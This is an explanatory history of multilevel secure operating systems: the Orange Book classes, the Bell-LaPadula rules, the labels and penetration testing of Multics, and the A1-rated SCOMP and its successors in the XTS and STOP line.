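# Multilevel secure operating systems and their deployment record

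## What is a multilevel secure operating system, and what did the Orange Book ask of it?

A multilevel secure (MLS) operating system holds information of several classifications, serves users with different clearances, and enforces the separation itself. It labels every file and every running program, compares labels at each access, and blocks any access that would move information from a higher label to a lower one. Neither a file's owner nor a program running on the owner's behalf can override this. The United States military wanted such systems by 1970 and paid for prototypes through that decade. In 1983 it published a standard for evaluating commercial ones, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC), better known as the Orange Book because of the color of its cover.

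### The practice before labels

In the 1960s, computer security depended mainly on locked doors. Schaefer, one of the architects of the Orange Book criteria, describes in the memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* how computers in guarded rooms ran users' punched-card jobs one after another. An agency with both Secret and Top Secret work could buy a machine for each, or run the two kinds of work in turn on one machine and clear it in between. The 1985 edition of the Orange Book reprinted a rule for the second approach (Department of Defense, 1985). A site could adjust the controls around a computer to match the classification of the material it was handling at the time, provided that the changeover procedures kept unauthorized people away from classified material and the system itself.

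Time-sharing made this arrangement unworkable by putting many users on one machine at once. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner describes the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which flew mostly unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 the command wanted to process the classified missions on its new mainframes while people without clearances used the same machines. Using two computers would have split a single flight schedule between them.

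A task force of the Defense Science Board, under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, had been studying the problem since 1967. According to Lipner, its members concluded in their 1970 report that current technology could not protect classified data on a system open to uncleared users, and that ordinary commercial software would not do so either. Schaefer writes that they also ranked the risk by what users could do, from the simplest case, where users could only fill in fixed queries, to the worst, where they could write any program they liked. The Ware report was classified Confidential, so few people outside the national security agencies read it.

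### Labels and dominance

A label consists of a level and a set of categories. The levels, in increasing order, are Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The categories are unordered subject markings, such as CRYPTO or NUCLEAR, that restrict material to people with a formal need for that subject. Label A *dominates* label B, written A ≥ B, when A's level is at least as high as B's and A's categories include all of B's.

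Take four labels:

- P = (Secret, no categories)
- Q = (Secret, {CRYPTO})
- R = (Top Secret, {NUCLEAR})
- S = (Top Secret, {CRYPTO, NUCLEAR})

S dominates the other three labels, and Q and R each dominate P. Q and R are incomparable. R does not dominate Q because it lacks CRYPTO, and Q does not dominate R because it has a lower level and lacks a category that R has. A person cleared to R therefore may not read a file labeled Q, although Top Secret outranks Secret. Any two labels have a lowest label that dominates both (S for Q and R) and a highest label that both dominate (P for Q and R). Mathematicians call such an ordering a lattice. The Department of Defense suggested that systems support at least 16 levels and 64 categories, which allows 2⁶⁸ different labels.

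The lattice lets a system label new data that a program makes from old data. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the Pentagon's research agency ARPA funded in the late 1960s, gave each new file the lowest label that dominated everything the user had opened in that session. It also limited the file's access list to people who had access to all those files. Schaefer, who worked with the system's Pentagon users, remembers that this confused and frustrated them because they would close a file and find that they could not open it again.

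### The two rules

In the early 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, an Air Force research contractor, wrote a mathematical model whose rules later systems adopted. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates it in simpler notation. A *subject* is a process acting for a user, and an *object* is a container such as a file. Each user has a fixed clearance, and each subject has a current level, which the user's clearance must dominate. A user cleared to Top Secret can therefore log in at Secret to write a Secret memo.

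The **simple security rule** applies to every subject s and object o:

s may read o only if clearance(s) ≥ label(o)

The **star property** applies to every subject that has no special exemption:

s may write o only if label(o) ≥ current(s)

s may read o only if current(s) ≥ label(o)

If such a subject can read one object and write another, the rules require that label(written) ≥ current(s) ≥ label(read), so anything it copies ends up at the same label or a higher one. A process that both reads and writes one file must run at that file's label. In the example above, a process at Q may read objects at P and Q and write objects at Q and S, but it may neither read nor write objects at R.

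Bell and LaPadula called a state secure when every access in it obeys both rules, and proved that a system stays secure if it starts secure and never grants an access that breaks either rule. Rushby found the results so obvious in his notation that he only outlined the proofs. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the machine holds each process to the accesses the system has granted it. Rushby also notes that Bell and LaPadula never formally defined "observe" or "alter", so a system designer has to decide which operations count as reading and which as writing.

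### How a Trojan horse gets past permissions

The simple security rule resembles the handling of paper documents, where a guard checks a reader's clearance. The star property has no obvious paper counterpart, since the military trusts cleared officers not to copy secrets into unclassified documents. It exists because computer users act through programs that other people wrote. Such a program could be a Trojan horse, which does something useful while secretly misusing the authority of whoever runs it.

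Suppose an analyst cleared to Secret shares a computer with a spy who has no clearance, and the computer has only discretionary access control, which lets each file's owner decide who may use it.

1. The spy writes a handy text formatter and hides in it a few lines that copy every file it opens. He also creates an empty file, *drop*, and gives the analyst permission to write to it.
2. The analyst runs the formatter on *plans*, a file that she has reserved for herself.
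3. The formatter runs with her authority. It asks to read *plans*, and the system agrees, because she is on the list.
4. The hidden lines ask to write to *drop*. The system agrees again, for the same reason.
5. The spy opens his own file and reads the plans.

The system enforced every permission correctly, but the secret still leaked. The permissions the analyst carefully set on *plans* didn't protect it, because the program inherited her rights, including the right to change those permissions.

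Labels block this attack. *Plans* is Secret. The spy can work only at Unclassified, so *drop* must be Unclassified for him to read it. The analyst's process runs at Secret so that it can read *plans*. Steps 1 to 3 go as before, but at step 4 the system refuses the write because Unclassified does not dominate Secret. The hidden code can loosen the permissions on *plans*, but the spy still lacks the clearance to read it. It can copy the text into a new file, but a Secret process can write only to files labeled Secret or above, which the spy cannot read. If the analyst runs the formatter at Unclassified, it cannot open *plans*. This protection works even if nobody inspects or suspects the formatter.

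This protection does not stop an insider with the same clearance and categories as his victim. If the spy had held a Secret clearance and the right categories, he could have made *drop* a Secret file and read the copy there without violating the star property. Only the discretionary permissions would have remained to protect the data, and the Trojan horse had already defeated those.

### The reference monitor and what it must contain

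These rules protect nothing unless some part of the machine applies them every time. In 1972 the Air Force convened a panel under James P. Anderson, a consultant, and Ted Glaser, both veterans of the Ware task force, and its report supplied the design idea that governed the next two decades. The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, an abstract gatekeeper between subjects and objects, and set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it:

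- nobody can tamper with it;
- every access goes through it;
- it is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

A *security kernel* is the hardware and software that implements this gatekeeper. The panel estimated, by Lipner's account, that the lack of secure multilevel systems cost $100 million a year, and it laid out a research program that would end in specifications for government purchases. When Lipner read the report forty years later, he was struck by how little it discussed the commercial computer industry, which also had other customers.

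Most commercial operating systems could not meet the third requirement, because their access checks were spread through a great deal of code. The Orange Book was meant for evaluating those products too, so it uses a wider term, the *trusted computing base* (TCB), for all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the policy to hold. The TCB can be small in a system built around a kernel, but it may be the entire operating system in an older system with security added later. The Orange Book warns that confidence in the TCB falls as its code grows.

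The TCB also has to include programs that are allowed to break the star property. Some legitimate work moves information to a lower classification, for example when an officer reviews a Secret document and releases it as Unclassified. Bell and LaPadula provided for *trusted subjects*, processes exempt from the star property because someone has established that they will not misuse the exemption. Lipner reports that the systems were unusable without such exceptions, but that allowing them meant the model's guarantee no longer covered every running program.

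A last gap is the *covert channel*, a way to signal through a shared resource that nobody meant for communication. For example, a Secret process can fill and empty a shared disk in a pattern that an Unclassified process can detect. The Department of Defense considered a covert channel's bandwidth high if it was more than 100 bits per second, and acceptable in most settings if it was less than 1 bit per second.

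### The Orange Book's ladder

The Air Force cancelled its largest kernel project in 1976. Steve Walker, who had funded security research at ARPA and then moved to the office of the Secretary of Defense, drove a change of strategy in the late 1970s. The government would publish criteria and grade the products that computer companies were already selling, instead of specifying secure systems and hiring contractors to build them. The Defense Department set up a center at the National Security Agency to do this in January 1981, with Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had proposed the security kernel, as deputy director. It became the National Computer Security Center (NCSC) in 1985. The center was chartered to make trusted systems widely available on the open market.

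Drafts of the criteria appeared from May 1982 in powder blue, white and olive green covers, before the orange edition of August 1983. The final text has four divisions, from D, for products that fail every higher class, up to A. It separates requirements for features, which are what the system does, from requirements for assurance, which is the evidence that the system does it correctly. The table follows the headings of the 1985 edition, counting policy and accountability as features, and design, testing, administration and documentation as assurance. Each row lists the main additions to the row above, and the C2 row includes the requirements C2 inherits from the minimal class C1.

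| Class | Features added | Assurance added |
|---|---|---|
| C2, Controlled Access Protection | Permissions that can single out one user; individual login; audit trail; no leftover data in reused storage | TCB protected from outside interference; tests for obvious flaws; manuals and test records |
| B1, Labeled Security Protection | Labels on processes, files, segments and devices; simple security rule and star property; correct labels on exported data and printed pages | Informal or formal policy model; separate address spaces; a team analyzes design, source and object code; vendor removes or neutralizes every flaw found |
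| B2, Structured Protection | Labels and mandatory rules on every resource that users can reach, even indirectly; trusted path for login; notice to users when their level changes | Formal policy model; modular TCB with least privilege; search for covert storage channels; configuration management; separate operator and administrator functions |
| B3, Security Domains | Access lists that can exclude named users; alarms when suspicious events accumulate; trusted path for other security actions, such as changing level | TCB stripped of code that protection does not need; search extended to all covert channels; safe recovery after a crash; no design flaws found in testing |
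| A1, Verified Design | None | Formal specification of the design, shown consistent with the policy model; formal covert channel analysis; specification mapped to source code; tamper-proof distribution to customers |

The *trusted path* in the table is a direct connection between the user and the TCB that no other program can imitate, so a fake login screen cannot collect passwords.

A B1 system already had to enforce both Bell-LaPadula rules on its files and processes, and from B2 upward vendors spent mainly on structure and proof. A1 added no functions to those of B3. It required formal verification of the design, but the vendor had to show only informally that the hardware and code matched the formal specification. The 1982 draft had included a further class, A2, with verification down to the source code. The final edition moved that idea into a section on future work, most of which it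 described as beyond the technology of the time. Testing also became more demanding in the higher divisions, with evaluators required to devise at least five attacks of their own on a C system, fifteen on a B system and twenty-five on an A1 system.

According to the Department of Defense, retrofitted systems belong low on this scale because adding security to an existing product spreads the TCB across most of the system, making it too complicated to analyze. Evaluators can only test it, and they cannot test something so complex exhaustively, so a later attack may always succeed.

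### Training wheels

This reasoning is why NCSC staff and their advisers nicknamed class B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". B1 let a company add labels to the operating system it already sold and learn how customers used them. The staff expected the company to move on to B2 and above, where, according to Lipner, they thought the interesting work was.

The 1982 draft of the Orange Book required labels at B1 but expressly left out the rule against writing down, so a Trojan horse could have copied Secret data into an Unclassified file on a conforming system. The final edition restored the rule, which had appeared in a 1979 MITRE proposal. Lipner, who reviewed the criteria at the time, says the change was made for application programmers. If labels were going to be everywhere, a program should not have to handle them one way on a B1 system and another way on a B2 system. He adds that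 nobody seems to have documented the reason when the change was made.

The 1982 draft also named example systems, which make the intended scale concrete. Lipner's list combines the draft with an address that Schell gave in the same month:

- C1 covered most mature commercial operating systems, Unix among them.
- C2 covered three add-on security packages for IBM's MVS mainframe system: RACF, ACF2 and Top Secret.
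- For B1 the draft mentioned only the retrofitting of mandatory controls to a mature system, and Schell named Honeywell's GCOS 3 as modified for the military command network.
- B2 was Multics, the time-sharing system from MIT and Honeywell, as modified for the Air Force's data center in the Pentagon.
- B3 was the version of Multics that the cancelled kernel project would have produced.
- A1 was a group of government-funded kernel systems: KVM, KSOS, SCOMP and the communications processors of an Air Force network named SACDIN.

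The model for B3 did not exist, and the candidates for A1 came from government contracts, not from the commercial product lines that the new strategy relied on. The NCSC dropped the examples before the final edition, so its evaluators had to interpret the wording without them. In 1984 they rated RACF, one of the draft's examples of C2, at C1. Lipner recalls that discussion at the time centered on RACF's failure to keep data from deleted files out of new ones.

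The NCSC's plan depended on buyers. Its staff assumed that vendors would take their existing products through C2, add labels for B1, and build B2 to A1 systems as demand grew. They also assumed that banks and other commercial customers would want mandatory controls as much as the military did. The Orange Book warned that many people still regarded trusted systems as something only national security needed, and that manufacturers would lack the motive to build such systems as long as this view persisted.

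## How did Multics enforce labels, and how did the Pentagon use it?

Multics, the Orange Book's model for class B2, acquired its labels because of one customer, the Air Force Data Services Center (AFDSC) in the Pentagon. The center processed data from Unclassified to Top Secret for Air Force headquarters and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. It dedicated whole computers to single clearance levels. Whitmore, Bensoussan and colleagues blamed this practice for poorly used machines and high costs in *Design for Multics Security Enhancements* (1973). The center wanted users cleared to Secret and users cleared to Top Secret to share one Multics. A programmer cleared only to Secret could then build a model, and an analyst could run it on Top Secret data that the programmer was not allowed to see. The designers required that sharing open no path for information between the two groups that would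 not exist if each had its own computer.

Paul Karger and Roger Schell write in *Thirty Years Later* that Honeywell, which sold Multics, at first turned down an Air Force proposal to improve the system's security because it considered Multics secure enough already. Karger and Schell, then Air Force officers, set out to collect evidence to the contrary by breaking into it.

### The 1974 penetration study

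Multics kept data in *segments*, which served as both files and regions of memory. For each segment a process was using, the operating system kept a descriptor with read, write and execute permissions, and the processor checked the descriptor every time the process accessed the segment. Programs also ran in one of eight concentric *rings*. Ring 0 held the core of the operating system and had the most privilege, while ordinary user programs ran in ring 4.

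Karger and Schell had both worked on Multics at MIT. They aimed to find one weakness each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures, and together spent less than half of one person's working time on the effort. They debugged their attacks on an Air Force Multics in Rome, New York, to avoid crashing the real target, MIT's machine, and being detected.

A program written to find hardware faults ran once a minute and tried something the processor should refuse. In 1,100 hours it found no failed components, but it did find a design error. If one instruction executed another in a different segment, and that second instruction followed a pointer into a third segment, the processor skipped the permission check on the third segment. Honeywell's engineers had introduced the error in a field modification at MIT and then made the same modification at every other site.

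One software flaw was in how ring 0 accepted requests. A user program could call a ring 0 routine and pass it a pointer to where the result should go. Ring 0 could write where the user could not, so a checking routine first followed the pointer and confirmed that the user had permission to write there. Karger and Schell constructed a pointer that advanced each time a routine followed it. The checking routine followed it to a harmless location and approved the request, and the ring 0 routine then followed it to a protected location and wrote there.

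Another flaw was in the module that reported errors to user programs, which had to run in a privileged mode in which the processor made no permission checks. The original design confined such code to ring 0, but switching rings for every error was slow, so the developers moved the module into the user's ring. A caller could then set a register that controlled where the module jumped while the checks were still off. One attempt to exploit the flaw crashed the system, and the maintenance staff blamed a disk error.

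With access to ring 0 data, the two officers could overwrite the user name that the system held for their process. This let them act as any user, including the security officer, while the list of logged-in users still showed their real identity. They could also reset files' last-modified dates, using a routine meant for maintenance staff that another bug had made available to everyone.

Karger and Schell also planted a *trap door*, a hidden way back in that would survive the repair of the original flaws. They altered the compiled code of a ring 0 routine so that a caller who supplied a secret 72-bit key could read or change any word that ring 0 could reach. They later put a harmless version, one instruction away from being usable, into the software for the next Multics processor, the Honeywell 6180, and confirmed that Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon. No one noticed it until about a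 year after they published their report, when auditors at a General Motors site came across an odd error code.

The attacks took an estimated 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time, excluding the hardware test program and password deciphering. The new processor closed the software holes described above by enforcing the rings in hardware, but it had holes of its own. The officers took under five hours to find and exploit one that gave ordinary users the powers of a system administrator. They demonstrated it to Honeywell in September 1973 by printing an illicit message on an operator's console in Phoenix, and Honeywell did not identify the cause until the following March.

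In their 1974 report, Karger and Schell concluded that Multics could not safely serve a mix of cleared and uncleared users. But they thought it was better structured than its competitors and therefore worth improving in two stages. In the short term, Honeywell could add labels and review the code for flaws. The Pentagon could then use the system in what Karger and Schell called a benign environment, where every user held at least a Secret clearance and administrators were willing to assume that none of them would attack it. In the longer term, the developers would have to rebuild Multics around a security kernel.

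The short-term recommendation relied on trust in the users because labels could not have stopped these attacks. In the design that followed, ring 0 stored each process's clearance in the same data segment as the user name that Karger and Schell had overwritten. Anyone who could repeat their attack could presumably have given himself a Top Secret clearance.

### How a process got its label

Honeywell, the Air Force and MITRE designed label enforcement for Multics between July and October 1973, with Schell, Karger and Lipner on the team. The design became known as the Access Isolation Mechanism (AIM). Whitmore and colleagues describe the planned version, and their preface mentions several minor changes made during construction. The plan allowed up to seven levels and sixteen categories, and the star property appeared in it as the "fixed level property".

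Each user logged in under a project, which was billed for the computer time. The system looked up the clearances of the person, the project, the person within that project, and the terminal, and limited the new process to the lowest of the four levels and the categories common to all four. For example, a colonel with a Top Secret clearance could get at most a Secret process at a Secret terminal. Users could also request a lower level or fewer categories. If a user tried to log in at a terminal rated above their clearance, the system alerted the operator, because that user should not have been able to enter the room.

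Only the system security officer could set clearances. A process kept its label for life, so a user who wanted to work at another level had to start a new process. The system printed the level on the terminal at the start and end of each session to discourage people from typing Top Secret text into a Secret file.

### What the system checked

Multics already stored each segment's access control list in the segment's *branch*, its entry in the containing directory. AIM put the label in the same place. When a process asked to use a segment, ring 0 compared the process's label with the segment's, combined the result with the access control list, and wrote the resulting permissions into the descriptor. The processor then enforced them at every reference, as it had before AIM.

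| Label of the process | Segment | Contents of a directory | Message to another process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the label of the target | Whatever the access list grants | Read and change, if the access list agrees | Allowed |
| Higher | Whatever the access list grants, minus writing | Read only, if the access list agrees | Refused |
| Lower | None | None | Allowed |

These rules were stricter than those of Bell and LaPadula, which let a Secret process write into a Top Secret file. The designers prohibited this for segments and directories because a process can destroy a file that it can write to, even if it cannot read it. They did let a process signal another at a higher level with a 72-bit message, since the message could not overwrite anything.

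Longer messages went through shared queues, and a process needed both read and write access to use one. Users could therefore exchange these messages only with processes at their own level. The same restriction applied to mailboxes and files of personal abbreviations. Whitmore and colleagues acknowledged that dividing a person's mail by clearance made little sense, but every mailbox needed a label, and only processes with that label could write to it.

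### Upgraded directories

Directories were harder to protect because their names, sizes and dates could carry information. If an Unclassified directory sat inside a Secret one, a Secret process could rename the outer directory, which would change the inner one's full path name, and an Unclassified process could notice the change. AIM therefore required every directory to have a label at least as high as its parent's. A segment had to have exactly the same label as its directory.

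A user who wanted to keep Top Secret files below a Secret directory had to create an *upgraded directory*:

1. Working at Secret, she created an empty directory inside the Secret one.
2. She gave it its own quota of storage.
3. She raised its label to Top Secret.
4. She started a Top Secret process and created her files there.

The separate quota was necessary because Multics counted a file's storage against the nearest directory above it that had a quota. Without a separate quota, every change in a Top Secret file's size would have affected a figure that Secret processes could read.

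The branch describing an upgraded directory took the higher label, but the directory's name kept the lower one. If Top Secret processes could have changed the name, a Secret process could have detected the change by trying to use the same name and seeing whether the system reported a duplicate. The system also no longer updated a segment's "last used" date when a process with a higher label read it.

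The designers knowingly left one of these channels open. The files in an upgraded directory counted against its own quota, but the pages of the directory itself counted against its parent's. A Top Secret Trojan horse could create entries until the directory reached a chosen size between 1 and 64 pages, and a cooperating Secret program could read the parent's total. This conveyed six bits, after which the two programs had to delete the directory and start again. Closing the channel would have meant redesigning the quota system, so the team recorded the creation of upgraded directories instead. The team estimated that sending 1,000 characters at once would have required 1,000 upgraded directories and a quota of 66,000 unused pages, which an auditor would probably have noticed.

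### Exempt processes

Some of the system's own processes could not do their work under these rules. The process that managed printing had to read and delete requests in queues at every level. The process that restored lost files had to write at every level, and the one that started the system had to read Top Secret backup tapes while running as Unclassified. In the Bell-LaPadula model, such processes are trusted subjects.

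Whitmore and colleagues considered two ways to grant exemptions from label checks. Ring 0 could provide a special routine for each exempt operation, which would limit the exemption to the duration of the call but require rewriting much of the system's software. Or a switch could turn off the checks for an entire process, which would be easy to build but would give the process far more power than it needed. The team expected to combine the two. MITRE's *A Security Compliance Study of the Air Force Data Services Center* (1976) mentions privilege bits that a process had to set before bypassing the controls, and the system logged each change to them.

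People also enforced part of the policy. The designers wanted punched cards in a different color for each classification, so if one color ran out, output at that level had to wait. Each tape drive had a label, but the software relied on the operator to mount a tape of the same classification.

### Two machines in a guarded site

Van Vleck, a former Multics developer, writes in *B2 Security Evaluation* that the AFDSC eventually installed six Multics systems, two of which held multilevel data. Every user of the systems that processed classified information had a clearance.

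The 1973 plan surrounded the software with physical protection. The computer room was a Top Secret area, and every terminal room, even one used only for Secret work, had Top Secret physical protection. Encrypted lines connected the rooms to the computer. Operators and maintenance engineers needed Top Secret clearances, and users could not mount their own tapes or disks.

According to the 1974 report, the center had originally hoped to serve users at every classification level and to avoid buying encryption devices for terminals that handled only unclassified work. AIM let users with two different clearances share a machine, but the plan excluded uncleared users and still required encryption on every line.

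The designers also relied on the site's protection when deciding which attacks not to prevent. A Trojan horse could imitate the command for starting a process at a higher level, so that a user believed she was working at Top Secret while the program saved what she typed in a Secret file. The designers could have prevented this by letting users move only to the same level or a lower one, but they decided that the restriction was not worth the inconvenience among cleared users.

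MITRE compared the finished system with the Pentagon's rules for classified computing in December 1976 and found "a high degree of compliance". The result deserves limited weight because MITRE had helped design the controls. MITRE also checked whether the required features existed, and a system can have all of them and still contain flaws like those Karger and Schell had exploited.

### Labels in every copy

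According to Van Vleck, the Air Force preferred a standard commercial product to a special military edition of Multics because it would be cheaper and would benefit from maintenance and improvements that Honeywell made for other customers. Honeywell therefore included AIM in every Multics it shipped. Customers could ignore AIM because, by default, it gave all data and users the lowest label, SYSTEM_LOW. With only one label in use, every comparison came out equal, so AIM never denied access.

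Commercial customers received labels because of an Air Force purchasing policy, so the number of Multics systems with AIM is a poor measure of demand for mandatory controls. A Honeywell office that hoped to sell computers to the AFDSC funded AIM together with ARPA, which wanted to show that the military was adopting its research. Even at the Pentagon, most Multics systems did not hold multilevel data.

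Karger and Schell believe that labels fitted in with applications better on Multics than on any later system because every copy of Multics shipped with them. They say application developers had to make sure that their programs worked with the controls, whereas on systems that sold labels as an option, many developers did not know the option existed. Their argument seems right about the programming interfaces, which were the same for everyone, but it is weaker for programs that developers tested only at SYSTEM_LOW. A program that wrote to a shared log or mailbox would have run without trouble there but could have failed on a machine with two levels.

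### Project Guardian

Schell started the second stage, the reconstruction around a kernel, in 1975. Honeywell, MIT, MITRE and the Air Force took part in Project Guardian, which aimed to produce an auditable version of Multics. In 1974 ring 0 contained about 44,000 lines of code, mostly in PL/I, and the trusted processes outside it contained another 10,000. Van Vleck explains that the security checks were mixed with so much other code that nobody could feasibly verify them.

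Much of this code, including the dynamic linker, was in ring 0 for speed. The linker connects a running program to the routines it calls by name. It did not need ring 0's privileges to keep the system secure, and ring 0 never used it. Researchers at MIT designed ways to move such functions out of ring 0, while a Honeywell team specified the kernel that would remain. The wider effort also produced SCOMP, which began as a secure communications processor for Multics.

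The Guardian prototypes suggested that the kernel could shrink by about half, leaving more than 20,000 lines to verify, and that the system would become slower. Van Vleck calls the slowdown "noticeable" but gives no percentage. He adds that Multics developers would have had to do much more work to solve the performance problems and adopt the new designs, and that Honeywell had nobody to spare for it.

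An order in August 1976 ended support for the Air Force's computer security work, including Guardian. Karger and Schell attribute the order to Air Force Systems Command, while Van Vleck attributes it to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Karger and Schell say the work was going well, was inexpensive by Pentagon standards and had support from users in all three services, though as participants they had an interest in saying so. Some of the researchers published results for several more years, but none of the restructuring reached the Multics product. The version that received a B2 rating in 1985 had labels but lacked the small kernel that Karger and Schell had considered essential for withstanding malicious users.

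## Which systems reached class A1, and where were they deployed?

Two commercial operating systems reached class A1. Honeywell's SCOMP received the rating in December 1984, and Gemini Computers' GEMSOS kernel received it in 1994 as part of a network processor. BLACKER, an encryption system for a single military network, also earned A1 certification. LOCK and the VAX security kernel were designed for A1 but never completed the evaluation.

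### SCOMP's hardware

Honeywell built SCOMP from a standard minicomputer, the Level 6 (later the DPS 6), by changing some instructions and adding a Security Protection Module (SPM). *A Framework for Evaluating Computer Architectures to Support Systems with Security Requirements* (Landwehr, Tretick and colleagues, 1987), written for the Navy, describes the result as a 16-bit machine with at most two megabytes of memory and four rings, numbered 0 to 3.

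The SPM sat between the processor and memory, and every memory request passed through it:

1. The running program supplied a virtual address.
2. The SPM looked up the descriptor for that part of memory in the tables belonging to the current process.
3. It compared the process's ring, r, with three ring numbers in the descriptor, R1, R2 and R3.
4. If the comparison succeeded, it sent the physical address on to memory. Otherwise it stopped the program with a trap.

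The descriptor also held a switch for each kind of access, and the SPM applied these rules:

- write, if the write switch is on and r ≤ R1
- read, if the read switch is on and r ≤ R2
- execute, if the execute switch is on and R1 ≤ r ≤ R2
- call as a service, if the execute switch is on and R1 ≤ r ≤ R3

If a system table has R1 = 1 and R2 = 3 and its read and write switches are on, every ring can read it, but only rings 0 and 1 can change it. A kernel routine with the numbers 0, 0 and 3 runs only in ring 0, though programs in every ring can call it. They must enter at its first instruction, because the SPM rejects calls to any other point.

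These descriptors contained no classification labels. As on Multics, software compared the labels first and the hardware enforced the result.

One of the new instructions addressed the kind of flaw that Karger and Schell had exploited in Multics, where ring 0 checked a user's pointer and then followed it again to a different address. On SCOMP, a routine could issue this instruction before using an address supplied by its caller. The SPM then checked the next access using the less privileged of their two rings, normally the caller's. The check and the access became a single step, and the processor accepted no interrupts until it was complete.

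The SPM also controlled input and output. On many computers, a disk or network controller can write anywhere in memory, so the software that operates it has to belong to the trusted computing base. SCOMP offered two ways to restrict such a device. In the "mapped" method, the SPM checked every memory reference the device made. In the faster "premapped" method, it checked once, gave the device a physical address and a range, and then relied on the device to stay within that range. SCOMP also let unprivileged programs issue three input and output commands that were restricted to privileged programs on the ordinary DPS 6, presumably because the SPM determined which process could control which device.

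### What the A1 rating covered

Honeywell wrote the SCOMP kernel in Pascal and its formal top-level specification in SPECIAL. SPECIAL was the language of the Hierarchical Development Methodology, a set of design and proof tools. The specification described how each kernel function changed the system's state, and the proof had to show that none of those functions, as specified, let information flow in violation of the security labels. The proof did not cover the Pascal code, and A1 did not require it to.

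SCOMP also had trusted software outside the kernel. Benzel and Tavilla (1985) present the verification of this software as a separate case study in *Trusted software verification*. They note that most earlier research had concerned kernels and that much less was known about verifying such software.

Honeywell asked for an evaluation of SCOMP in the summer of 1982, before the criteria were final. *Analysis of a Kernel Verification* (Benzel, 1984) calls SCOMP the first commercially available operating system with formal verification, and the first to be judged against the A1 requirements for formal verification. The official evaluation, *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1* (Padilla and Benzel, 1985), confirmed that the system met every A1 requirement. STOP, the SCOMP Trusted Operating Program, was the product's software. Honeywell had corrected every implementation flaw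 found in testing, but the evaluators expressly declined to guarantee that no others remained.

Landwehr and colleagues were similarly cautious, and thought that proving a large system correct down to its hardware was not yet feasible. Even a complete proof could contain errors, and it would not cover attacks that exploited hardware faults. In their view, confidence usually came from several independent controls that would all have to fail at once. They found that SCOMP had no hardware support for identifying operators, and that only a lock on the control panel restricted access to it.

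### From SCOMP to the XTS-400

Honeywell followed SCOMP with the XTS-200, and the XTS-300 then moved the system to Intel processors. Both held B3 ratings, one class below A1. The next model, the XTS-400, was evaluated under the Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book. The Common Criteria's Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) run from 1 to 7, and a plus sign means a product also met some requirements beyond its level. By 2005 BAE Systems, a British defense company with a large American business, owned the XTS line.

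OSNews reported that the XTS-400 was the first operating system to reach EAL5 or higher. That was still well below SCOMP's old A1 rating, which corresponds roughly to EAL7 according to *Lessons Learned from Building a High-Assurance Crypto Gateway* (Weissman and Levin, 2011).

The fullest public description of the XTS-400 is *Validation Report BAE Systems Information Technology, Inc. XTS-400 Version 6.4.U4* (2008), from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American part of the scheme. A commercial laboratory did most of the evaluation, and the NSA analyzed the product's vulnerabilities.

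By then STOP ran on ordinary Intel Xeon servers and could run many Linux programs without changes. It still had four layers, arranged by hardware privilege. The kernel, in the most privileged layer, enforced all the mandatory rules. The file system was above it, followed by the services that imitated Linux, and then the trusted programs and user commands. The system supported 16 levels and 64 categories, as the Orange Book had suggested.

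STOP had a second set of labels, for integrity, which followed a model by Kenneth Biba. Biba's rules reverse those of Bell and LaPadula. A process may not read data of lower integrity than its own or write to data of higher integrity, so an untrusted program cannot corrupt a trusted file. STOP used these labels to protect its own audit records and to separate the administrator and operator roles.

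BAE later began selling STOP without tying it to a particular machine. Communications Security Establishment Canada's *EAL 4+ Evaluation of BAE Systems STOP OS™ v7.3.1* (2012) rated a new generation of the system EAL4+, one level below the XTS-400. In a press release that Dark Reading carried the following month, BAE noted that EAL4+ was the highest rating other countries would recognize by agreement, and said the certificate covered all x86 hardware, physical or virtual.

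The table gives the SCOMP rating and the later certificates. The dates for the XTS-400 and STOP 8.8.2 come from sec-certs, a project that uses software to collect data from certification documents.

| Product | Hardware | Rating | Date or period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOMP, STOP 2.1 (Honeywell) | DPS 6 minicomputer with SPM | A1 | December 1984 | Landwehr and colleagues |
| XTS-400, STOP 6.0.E (BAE) | Intel x86 | EAL4+ | March 2004 to 2012 | sec-certs |
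| XTS-400, STOP 6.1.E (BAE) | Intel x86 | EAL5+ | March 2005 to September 2012 | sec-certs |
| XTS-400, STOP 6.4 UKE (BAE) | XTS-400 Model 3200UKE | EAL5+, in Britain | March 2008 to April 2013 | sec-certs |
| XTS-400, STOP 6.4.U4 (BAE) | Intel Xeon servers | EAL5+ | July 2008 to July 2012 | sec-certs |
| STOP 7.3.1 (BAE) | Any x86, real or virtual | EAL4+, in Canada | January 2012 | Communications Security Establishment Canada |
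| STOP 8.8.2 (BAE) | Outside the evaluation | No EAL; standard operating system profile | September 2023 to September 2028 | sec-certs |

### A valid certificate without labels

STOP is still certified, but its current certificate covers much less than the earlier ones did. In 2008 the British and American evaluators both tested the XTS-400 against the Labeled Security Protection Profile, a set of requirements for systems with labels. For release 8.8.2, BAE used a general profile for operating systems. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* compares the requirements for this release with those for the British version of the XTS-400. The older list includes control of information flow between labels and analysis of covert channels, but the newer list has neither. The newer evaluation also required only the most basic level of vulnerability analysis.

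The profile's assumptions also differ from those behind A1. It assumes that the user "is not willfully negligent or hostile" and that the hardware is trustworthy, whereas Padilla and Benzel evaluated SCOMP's hardware and software together. STOP 8.8.2 may enforce labels as strictly as its predecessors, but its certificate is no evidence that it does.

### Why the line survived in guards

BAE now sells STOP mainly as a component of guards, machines that check data passing between networks of different classifications. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* lists STOP as part of two products, XTS Guard 7 and the one-way XTS Diode, and as a separate 64-bit operating system. BAE claims that STOP's mandatory access control cannot be switched off and that the system is less than a tenth the size of the Linux kernel.

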